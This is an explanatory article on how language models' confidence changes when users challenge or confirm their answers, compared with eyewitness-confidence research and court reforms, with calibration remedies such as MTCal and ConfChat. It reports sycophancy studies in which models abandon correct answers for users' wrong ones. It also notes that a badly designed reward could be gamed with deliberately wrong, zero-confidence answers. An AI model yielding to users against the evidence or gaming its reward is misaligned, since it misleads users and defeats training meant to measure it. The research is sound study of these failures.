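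### "Yes, that's correct"

The confirming message most closely resembles telling an eyewitness, "Good. You identified the actual suspect." Witnesses who heard such a remark reported about 30 points more certainty than those who heard nothing. The user told the model "Yes, that's correct" whether or not the answer was right, so 81 of the 200 confirmations endorsed a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 0.10 after this message, the same drop as when the user asked for the answer again. It fell by 0.06 after a stronger confirmation, in which the user repeated the model's answer and called it correct. Stated confidence rose after confirmation in the other two models, but only by 0.01 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.04 in Qwen2.5-14B.

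Stated confidence in the wrong answers could have risen without showing in the Qwen2.5-7B average, but only if confidence in the 119 right answers fell by more than about 0.17. That is possible but seems unlikely after a user has just confirmed them. The two experiments also differed in that the witnesses had to remember how certain they had been, while the model reported its confidence at that moment.

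A user's agreement can still make a model keep an answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave ten models conversations containing a verdict that the model reached in only a minority of its own attempts. When the user endorsed this verdict, eight of the ten models became less likely to change it. The experiment didn't measure confidence.

In another experiment, models received feedback after each answer on whether it was right. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six models on pairs of words. Sometimes the user supplied the second word, and sometimes the model generated it. Later, the model had to identify where each word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

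Models that received feedback gave lower ratings overall, especially for words they had made up themselves. Their ratings were also less informative. They were slightly lower for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas without feedback they were slightly higher. Llama 3.3 70B got better at the task in the shorter version, but its confidence became worse than chance at predicting which answers were right (AUROC 0.34). However, models received each verdict with the next question, after they had already rated the answer. The experiment therefore shows how a series of verdicts affects later ratings, not whether "correct" makes a model more confident in the answer it has just given.

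### The other measures disagree

The remaining columns of Tran's table show different results for the same conversations. Sequence likelihood rose by 0.14 when the user asked again or agreed. Repeated text is easy to predict, so this rise doesn't have to reflect any new belief. P(True) barely changed after either message.

The probe is a linear classifier, like those in the abstention experiments. Tran trained it on the model's activations to separate right first answers from wrong ones, then left it unchanged for the second turn. Its score rose by an average of 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong when the model was asked to answer again. It also rose on the 67 of these that the model repeated word for word. If the score measured truth, it should have stayed low for all these answers.

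Part of what looks like growing confidence in a mistake may come from how Tran fitted the probe. The probe separated right from wrong answers perfectly on its own training questions, so the scores for wrong answers must have started near zero, with little room to fall. That may be why the rise appeared in all 24 combinations of model and questions.

Tran therefore retrained the probe and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. The rise on Qwen2.5-7B shrank only slightly, to 0.32, and Llama-3-8B showed smaller rises of 0.20 after a repeated request and 0.12 after confirmation. Qwen2-7B showed no clear change. The score fell on Mistral-7B and Phi-4, while on Qwen2.5-14B it fell after the repeated request but rose after confirmation. For most of the models, then, there is no good evidence that anything the probe detects grows stronger when a model keeps a wrong answer.

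The disagreement also affects calibration. After the challenge that named a wrong answer, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence improved from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of its sequence likelihood worsened from 0.23 to 0.41. The improvement means little, because stated confidence stayed far below accuracy. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44% and average stated confidence from 28% to 10%, so the gap between them grew from 31 points to 34.

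### Confidence in answers that survive

In the Almaty example, the model keeps its answer, and two studies tracked stated confidence in such answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 over several rounds of persuasion. Confidence stayed high when a model kept its answer to the end, but fell round by round before a model gave its answer up. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer against criticism didn't become less confident, and one that accepted the other's answer usually became considerably more confident.

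Both results describe confidence that stays the same, not confidence that rises as a model defends a wrong answer, and neither is specific to wrong answers. Steady confidence can still be a fault, because a model that remains 90% confident in a wrong answer after a good objection has not taken the objection into account.

Asking a model for a confidence score with each answer may itself make the model easier to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* found this effect in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

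Answers that survive a challenge also tend to be the ones the model was surer of at the start. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this by having seven models answer each question 50 or 100 times. The researchers then let the model choose an answer and suggested a different, wrong one. On economics questions, models switched 10% of the time when all their earlier attempts had agreed and 38% of the time when they hadn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7% and 77%. A challenge can therefore produce the same selection effect as in the earlier example of 100 wrong answers. But models still abandoned 29% of their unanimous answers on medical diagnosis questions.

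The wording of a model's reply to a challenge is a poor substitute for a confidence rating. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that replies in which models kept a right answer were longer than those in which they gave it up (about 1,800 characters against 1,150) and contained more phrases such as "I disagree" and "I maintain". A model has to write something like this to reject an argument, so the firmer language may reflect the act of disagreeing rather than greater confidence. Models can also sound as if they are conceding while they keep their answer. In an experiment in Lee's *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the small open model OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it dropped only 20% of its right answers.

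### Surer of a new mistake

Models can give a high probability to a wrong answer that a user has persuaded them to accept. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then sent it messages designed to persuade it to change its answers. Between the first and second turns, the expected calibration error of its sequence likelihood rose by 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on three sets of questions. At the second turn, confidence was well above accuracy. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

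Suppose a model says that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana, with a sequence likelihood of 70%. The user insists that it is Almaty, and the model switches to Almaty, with a likelihood of 90%. As with any switch, the two likelihoods are for different answers. The model has made a new mistake, and its probability for Almaty may have been very low before the user objected. Unlike a witness who defends her choice, the model has abandoned its original answer.

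Much of the new confidence seems to come from the text of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues also scored the second-turn answers as if they directly followed the original question, with the persuasion removed. Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn ECE was then about 8%, compared with 26% with the full conversation included. Once a user has written "Almaty", the model becomes likely to repeat the word, whatever it would otherwise answer about Kazakhstan.

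P(True) can reveal this. Tran found that when Qwen2.5-7B gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85. The model had adopted the user's answer but, when asked, rated it as probably false.

The persuasion study also measured stated confidence. Its ECE rose in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, but lower accuracy alone could have caused that. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, stated ECE rose from 44% to 58%, whereas in Tran's experiment it fell for the same model on questions from the same source. A change in ECE is therefore not a reliable measure of how persuasion affects stated confidence.

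### Opinions, disputes and written working

Recent models differ greatly in when they give way to a user, and a single score per model hides this. Huang and Zhang built a test called SycoLens and ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each replay gave the model a question, an answer and one line from the user, then asked it to answer again. A matched control removed only the user's line. They measured the line's effect as the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it, so random variation between attempts doesn't count as giving way.

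Some of the user's lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering one. In the main test, the model read 240 short moral stories and judged whether an action in each was wrong or acceptable. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was 3 points after the stated opinion and 15 points after the mild dispute.

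The two kinds of pressure ranked ten of the models in almost unrelated orders. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.82 among the opinion lines, 0.88 among the civil disputes, and −0.01 between the two groups. The separation persisted with 80 new stories and reworded lines, but it shrank when the models had to answer yes or no instead of writing freely, so it depends partly on the format. A model's response to "Are you sure?" is therefore not a safe basis for predicting its response to "I think it's acceptable".

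Moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems that involved updating two counters over many rounds and saying whether one of them ended above a threshold. After most of the civil challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in, a difference that the flip rate alone could fail to show. When it was given a fairly confident opposing opinion, 98% of its replies without visible working changed the answer, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

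The researchers then replaced Sonnet's answers with their own texts. When the planted text contained the full, correct calculation, a challenge raised the share of abandoned answers by only 4 to 6 points. When it gave just the resulting number and verdict, a challenge raised the share by 17 to 32 points. Including a calculation also reduced the effect of a challenge when the answer was wrong. When the researchers introduced an error into one round of the calculation, the effects of the two dispute lines were 29 and 41 points smaller than when the text gave only a wrong answer.

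This is the closest parallel to a witness who has rehearsed her reasons, but Sonnet still corrected the faulty calculation more often than it abandoned the sound one. Under those disputes, it corrected the faulty one in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the sound one in 6% and 4%. The test used 21 sets of problems. On new problems, the protective effect of correct working was no longer clear, and for Haiku it reversed under the opposing opinion.

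In the moral stories, a written rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only about 3 points on average. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument produced much of that reduction, so the content of the reasons may matter less than the presence of a paragraph.

SycoLens measures changes of answer, not confidence. A model that keeps a wrong answer because of faulty working might report 95% or 55%.

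A model that resists users' false claims isn't necessarily good at judging its own answers. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on questions about geometry and physics in pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest right answers when users made false claims, but it also corrected the fewest wrong answers.

### Errors that stay, and what repairs them

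Models rarely correct some wrong answers unless they are given the right one. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after Tran asked it once to answer again. When Tran kept asking, it had corrected three of them by the tenth turn. Starting a new conversation corrected none.

The new conversation is weaker evidence than it seems that the error comes from what the model has learned and not from its commitment to the earlier answer. The software always chose the most likely next word, so the same question in an empty conversation would normally produce the same answer, however unsure the model was.

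There are signs that the model was unsure of the wrong answers it kept through repeated questioning. When the user allowed it to abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of these persistent errors and on 62% of the correct answers it had kept. The fact that a model keeps an answer is therefore poor evidence that it is sure of it.

Stating the right answer repaired 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Later tests on four models followed a plan fixed in advance. Under the planned scoring method, every message that didn't include an answer repaired less than 15% of the errors. Under one alternative method, the repair rate for one model just reached 15%.

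Tran had asked for brief replies, but Lee found that reply length matters a great deal. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens for its reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%.

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how many right answers the model has to lose. If a is the share it got right at first, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, then

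change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B got 660 right and 340 wrong at first. With the longer replies, it corrected about 147 wrong answers and changed about 90 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 57. With the shorter ones, it lost slightly more right answers than it gained. The FlipFlop result may therefore partly reflect how much room the models had to reconsider, as well as their willingness to defer.

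The challenge may not have caused the improvement. Lee recorded the first answer before the model had done any reasoning, so some or all of the 43% could be errors that reasoning would have prevented without a user objecting. Choosing the right answer from four options is also easier than recalling it from memory, as Tran's trivia questions required. The two findings are compatible if more reasoning can correct mistakes in reasoning but can't supply a fact the model doesn't have.

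A model may recognise a right answer that it rarely produces on its own. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) asked OpenAI models how fast a basketball would be moving at the bottom of a ramp. GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting chose the expert answer, which treats the ball as a rolling hollow sphere, only 2.5% of the time. The researchers then presented one worked answer as the model's own and had the user reply with a different one. The model then chose the expert answer 72% of the time, although that answer appeared in only four of the six pairings.

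Users don't always know the right answer, so Tran also tried inserting a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. Across four models, the best-matching sentence that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors, compared with 2% to 12% for the best-matching sentence that lacked it. When Tran added a sentence of the second kind after answers that had been right, 22% to 70% of those answers became wrong.

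## Ways to keep confidence tied to the evidence

A wrong answer is hard to correct when nobody knows the right one. It is often easier to keep confidence in the answer from rising without new evidence, or at least to record the initial confidence. Police and courts have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers have.

### In the lineup room

*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes the case of Jennifer Thompson. She hesitated over police photographs for nearly five minutes before picking Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, and said, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that confirmed her choice, and by the trial in 1985 she was confident. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when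 she first picked his photograph.

To prevent this, researchers recommend that the officer running the lineup not know which person is the suspect, so that the officer can't reveal it to the witness. The officer should also ask the witness how certain she is as soon as she chooses, and record her answer before anyone comments on the choice. If every available officer knows who the suspect is, putting each photograph in a folder and shuffling the folders can keep the officer from knowing which one the witness is looking at.

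Giving officers a script isn't enough to keep them from influencing a witness's confidence. In a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, people acting as lineup administrators had instructions not to depart from a script. The researchers led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person in that position reported much more confidence than witnesses whose administrators had no such belief. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

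Lineup administrators also keep more complete records when they don't know who the suspect is. In a 2014 experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, administrators who knew often failed to record that a witness had picked a filler, while those who didn't know recorded every choice. Picking a filler is some evidence that the suspect is innocent, so leaving it out makes the case against the suspect look stronger.

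Asking about certainty early may protect the witness's memory as well as the record. In *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections* (1999), Wells and Bradfield tested 156 witnesses who had all picked an innocent person. Feedback had less effect on witnesses who had first thought privately about how certain they were and how good their view had been. Thinking about these things after the feedback did not reduce its effect. The private thinking also raised confidence somewhat in witnesses who heard no feedback, which is a drawback. The witnesses in Greenspan and Loftus's experiment misremembered a certainty they had stated aloud a week earlier, so a written or filmed record is safer than memory.

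### How accurate first statements are

An early statement of confidence is worth keeping only if it helps predict accuracy. Wixted and Wells reanalysed experiments in which researchers recorded witnesses' certainty soon after they chose from a fair lineup, one where the suspect didn't stand out. In the 15 experiments with a 100-point scale, witnesses who picked the suspect with 90% to 100% certainty were right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 63.7% for those with 0% to 20% certainty. Guessing would usually give 50%, because about half the lineups contained the culprit.

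These figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, since police know that fillers are innocent. Most of the experiments also had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells estimated how many witnesses would have picked one by dividing the number of wrong picks by the lineup size. If 60 witnesses confidently pick the culprit and 12 confidently pick someone from six-person lineups without him, about 2 of those 12 would have picked an innocent suspect. The accuracy of suspect picks is then 60 out of 62, or 97%. Counting all 12 wrong picks lowers it to 60 out of 72, or 83%.

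Counting picks of fillers as errors makes the comparison with a language model fairer, because nobody screens out a model's wrong answers in advance. Counted this way, the most certain witnesses in one of the experiments, by Brewer and Wells, were right 84.9% of the time and the least certain 26.6%, so confidence was still strongly related to accuracy.

Evidence from real cases is indirect because nobody knows for sure who is guilty. In a 2013 study with the Houston police, officers who didn't know the suspect ran 348 six-person lineups. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. With five fillers per lineup, 17 filler picks imply about 3 picks of innocent suspects, which would make 69 of the 72 correct, or 96%. This estimate assumes the lineups were fair, which the researchers checked on a sample of 30.

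High confidence is much less reliable when a police lineup is unfair. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, people who picked the suspect with high confidence were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% in fair lineups.

Accuracy also depends on how often police put the culprit in the lineup. If one lineup in ten contained the culprit, evidence that gives 97.1% accuracy in the laboratory would give about 79%. The Houston researchers estimated that 35% of their lineups contained the culprit. In an earlier study of 306 lineups in Northern California, police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases and minimal evidence in another 30%.

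The main dispute is over how much of this applies to ordinary police work. Wixted and Wells limit their claim about high certainty to "pristine" conditions: one suspect per lineup, a suspect who doesn't stand out, a warning that the culprit may be absent, an administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect, and an immediate statement of certainty. In 2001 no US jurisdiction required administrators to be kept uninformed in this way, and by 2017 many still didn't. An Association for Psychological Science page with the same title as their paper summarises the responses. Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan found that police follow some of these practices more consistently than others, and asked what to make of lineups that meet only some of the conditions. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) replied that the conditions are sufficient for certainty to predict accuracy, but may not be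 necessary.

Both points seem right. A first statement taken without one of the safeguards still has some value, but the 97% figure doesn't apply to it. Low initial certainty is a warning under any conditions, and that warning could have helped Cotton.

### Henderson and Lawson

Courts have used the research on feedback to change how they treat eyewitness identifications. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court gave judges guidance on assessing such evidence. New Jersey Courts' *Eyewitness Identification (State v. Henderson)* (2012) announced new court rules and jury instructions based on that decision and two related ones. In a 2020 ruling published by New Jersey Courts, judges applying these rules found that a robbery defendant was entitled to a hearing because police had not recorded the victim picking his photograph and saying she was 80% certain.

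Oregon's old test allowed an identification from a suggestive procedure if other factors, including the witness's view, attention and certainty, showed it was reliable. Confirming feedback inflates what witnesses report about all three, so a suggestive procedure could help create the evidence used to excuse it. The Oregon Supreme Court revised the test in *State v. Lawson* (2012). According to Willamette Law Online's *State v. Lawson* (2012), the state must now show that the identification rests on what the witness personally perceived. The Innocence Project's *Eyewitness Identification Reform in Oregon* reports that police responded by using lineup administrators who don't know which person is the suspect and by recording witnesses' statements of confidence.

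Wixted and Wells think some courts discount eyewitness confidence too much. New Jersey instructs jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy, without distinguishing certainty at the lineup from certainty at trial. A juror who followed this instruction might ignore a witness's hesitation at the first identification.

### The same precautions for models

The simplest method is to ask a model for its confidence with its first answer and save the number. Zhang and colleagues challenged models with persuasive messages and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated before the challenge. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error was 22% at the first turn and 42% at the second. Some of that increase came from the model giving up right answers, however, and a rating saved for the old answer doesn't apply to the new one.

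Saving a model's first confidence rating also preserves any error in it. A witness's first statement is valuable because it is fairly accurate under good conditions, but models' first ratings are often badly calibrated.

Models also differ from witnesses in that a jury wants to know what the witness remembers, and can weigh a confession or a DNA test separately, while a user usually wants the model's overall estimate. That estimate should change if the user produces a reliable document, so a saved rating is better used to check later ratings than to replace them.

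A second precaution is to hide the first answer before asking again. In the latitude experiment, this removed Gemma 3 12B's rise in confidence when there was no advice, but the model changed its answer far too readily when advice contradicted it. Presenting the answer as someone else's also lowers stated confidence, but researchers measured this only when nothing challenged the answer.

Checking a claim in a new session works best when the claim is easy to test on its own, such as the false factors GPT-4 gave. It didn't correct the trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating. In the factor test, the model had given its reply without interruption, so the test doesn't show how well a model would check a claim that a user had disputed.

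### MTCal

Software can estimate confidence from a language model's activations instead of asking the model for a number. Zhang and colleagues built a small two-layer network for this, called MTCal, and trained it on conversations that included challenges, without changing the language model. At each turn, MTCal averages the activations from the language model's last layer and converts the average into a confidence score.

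The researchers grouped the training replies at each turn by sequence likelihood, then trained the network to predict each group's accuracy. Suppose 100 second-turn replies have a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9, and 50 of them are right. The target for all 100 is 0.5. First-turn replies in the same likelihood range might be right 80% of the time, and their target would be 0.8.

MTCal, which keeps the turns separate, had a second-turn ECE of 2.3% for Llama on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 21.3% for a version of the network that ignored turns when grouping replies. The table compares MTCal with other ways of measuring confidence at the second turn. Apricot is a separate language model trained to estimate confidence, which here received only the original question and the latest answer.

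| Second-turn ECE on TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 41.7% | 58.2% | 30.9% |
| Sequence likelihood | 26.4% | 33.4% | 15.5% |
| Sequence likelihood, conversation removed | 8.1% | 24.7% | 10.3% |
| Apricot, conversation removed | 5.2% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| MTCal | 2.3% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

The fall from 26.4% to 2.3% for Llama is impressive, but removing the conversation, without any training, would achieve about three-quarters of it. MTCal made much more difference for Qwen. For Gemma, MTCal was no better than Apricot, and the paper gives MTCal's result as 9.15% in one place and 10.15% in another.

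MTCal can also have a low ECE without being good at picking out wrong answers, because every reply in a training group has the same target. The Brier score, which also reflects how well a measure separates right answers from wrong ones, improved less than ECE. For Llama on TriviaQA, it fell from 0.222 with sequence likelihood to 0.200 with MTCal over all turns.

MTCal needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. It also needs answers marked right or wrong. For each set of questions, the researchers used 800 for training and 200 more to choose the best version, with conversations of up to five turns. A network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on two other question sets. All the replies were one to four words long. MTCal gives each reply a single score, so it can't yet show which claim in a long answer is doubtful.

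Unlike most of the methods here, MTCal was designed for use after a challenge. But the test messages were all critical, so the results don't cover a user who says "yes, that's correct". The researchers also chose the messages at random, whether or not the model was right, while real users may object more often to wrong answers. If 60% of the answers a model keeps after a random challenge are right, only a third would be right when users challenge wrong answers three times as often as right ones. MTCal would need training on conversations like those it will be used in.

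Even a well-calibrated score can rise after a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. Its MTCal score rises from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75 as it keeps the answer through two challenges. When it switches to Henry of Grosmont, the new answer scores 0.44. The rise makes sense if answers the model keeps under challenge are more often right, but a wrong answer it kept might get the same increase, because calibration requires only that scores match accuracy on average.

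### ConfChat

Zhang and colleagues also used MTCal's scores to influence what the model writes, in a method called ConfChat. At each step, it takes the five most likely next tokens and scores each as

score = 0.4 × the model's probability + 0.6 × MTCal's confidence

From the second turn on, it adds each token's first-turn score to its current score, and the token with the highest total wins.

Suppose Astana and Almaty are single tokens, and the model first scores Astana at 0.67 and Almaty at 0.29. The user then insists on Almaty, and the second-turn scores are 0.42 for Astana and 0.56 for Almaty. The model would switch to Almaty if it used only the second-turn scores. Adding the scores from both turns gives 1.09 for Astana and 0.85 for Almaty, so the model keeps Astana, the right answer.

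If the model had started with Almaty, the same sum would have favored that wrong answer. ConfChat is designed to give weight to the first answer, which helps only if first answers are better than the ones users argue for. That was probably true in these tests, because most of the messages named no answer and the suggested answers on the science questions were always wrong.

ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3%, and accuracy then stayed steadier than when the researchers warned the model about misleading users or showed it its own confidence. They didn't test ConfChat with users who supplied the right answer, the case where holding on to a first answer would do the most harm. ConfChat is also slower, because MTCal has to score several candidates for every token.

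### Changing the stated number

Neither method changes the confidence a model reports when a user asks how sure it is. Zhao and colleagues lowered this reported confidence directly by adjusting the model components that raise it. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they tested, the adjustment cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.65 to 0.07 on PopQA's factual questions. However, the model rated each answer immediately after giving it, so the result doesn't show whether the adjustment would still work after the answer was challenged.

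Developers can also train a model to report better numbers. One way is to subtract a penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time. If it reports 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it reports 90%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. Reporting the true rate always gives the lowest average penalty.

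With the first term included, a model that reports its true probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without that term, it could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

Training doesn't always reach this ideal. Leng and colleagues' retrained reward model lowered ECE, but the 2026 studies of reinforcement learning described earlier had mixed results.

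ADVICE, a training method from 2025, is designed to make a model's confidence rating depend more on the answer it is rating. This addresses a weakness, since Kim and Kang found that models rated correct answers only slightly higher than another model's wrong ones. But even a rating that depends on an answer's content can be higher when the answer appears as the model's own.

Most of this training concerns first answers. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier calibration research as largely limited to single questions, and a model trained that way receives no penalty for raising its stated confidence when a user asks "are you sure?" The reward could score later turns too. If a model kept answers that were right 70% of the time but raised its confidence from 70% to 90% on the second turn, its average penalty on that turn would be 0.25 instead of 0.21. The training conversations would need users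 who challenge some right answers and confirm some wrong ones, or the model could learn to treat every user's reply as proof of whether its answer was right.
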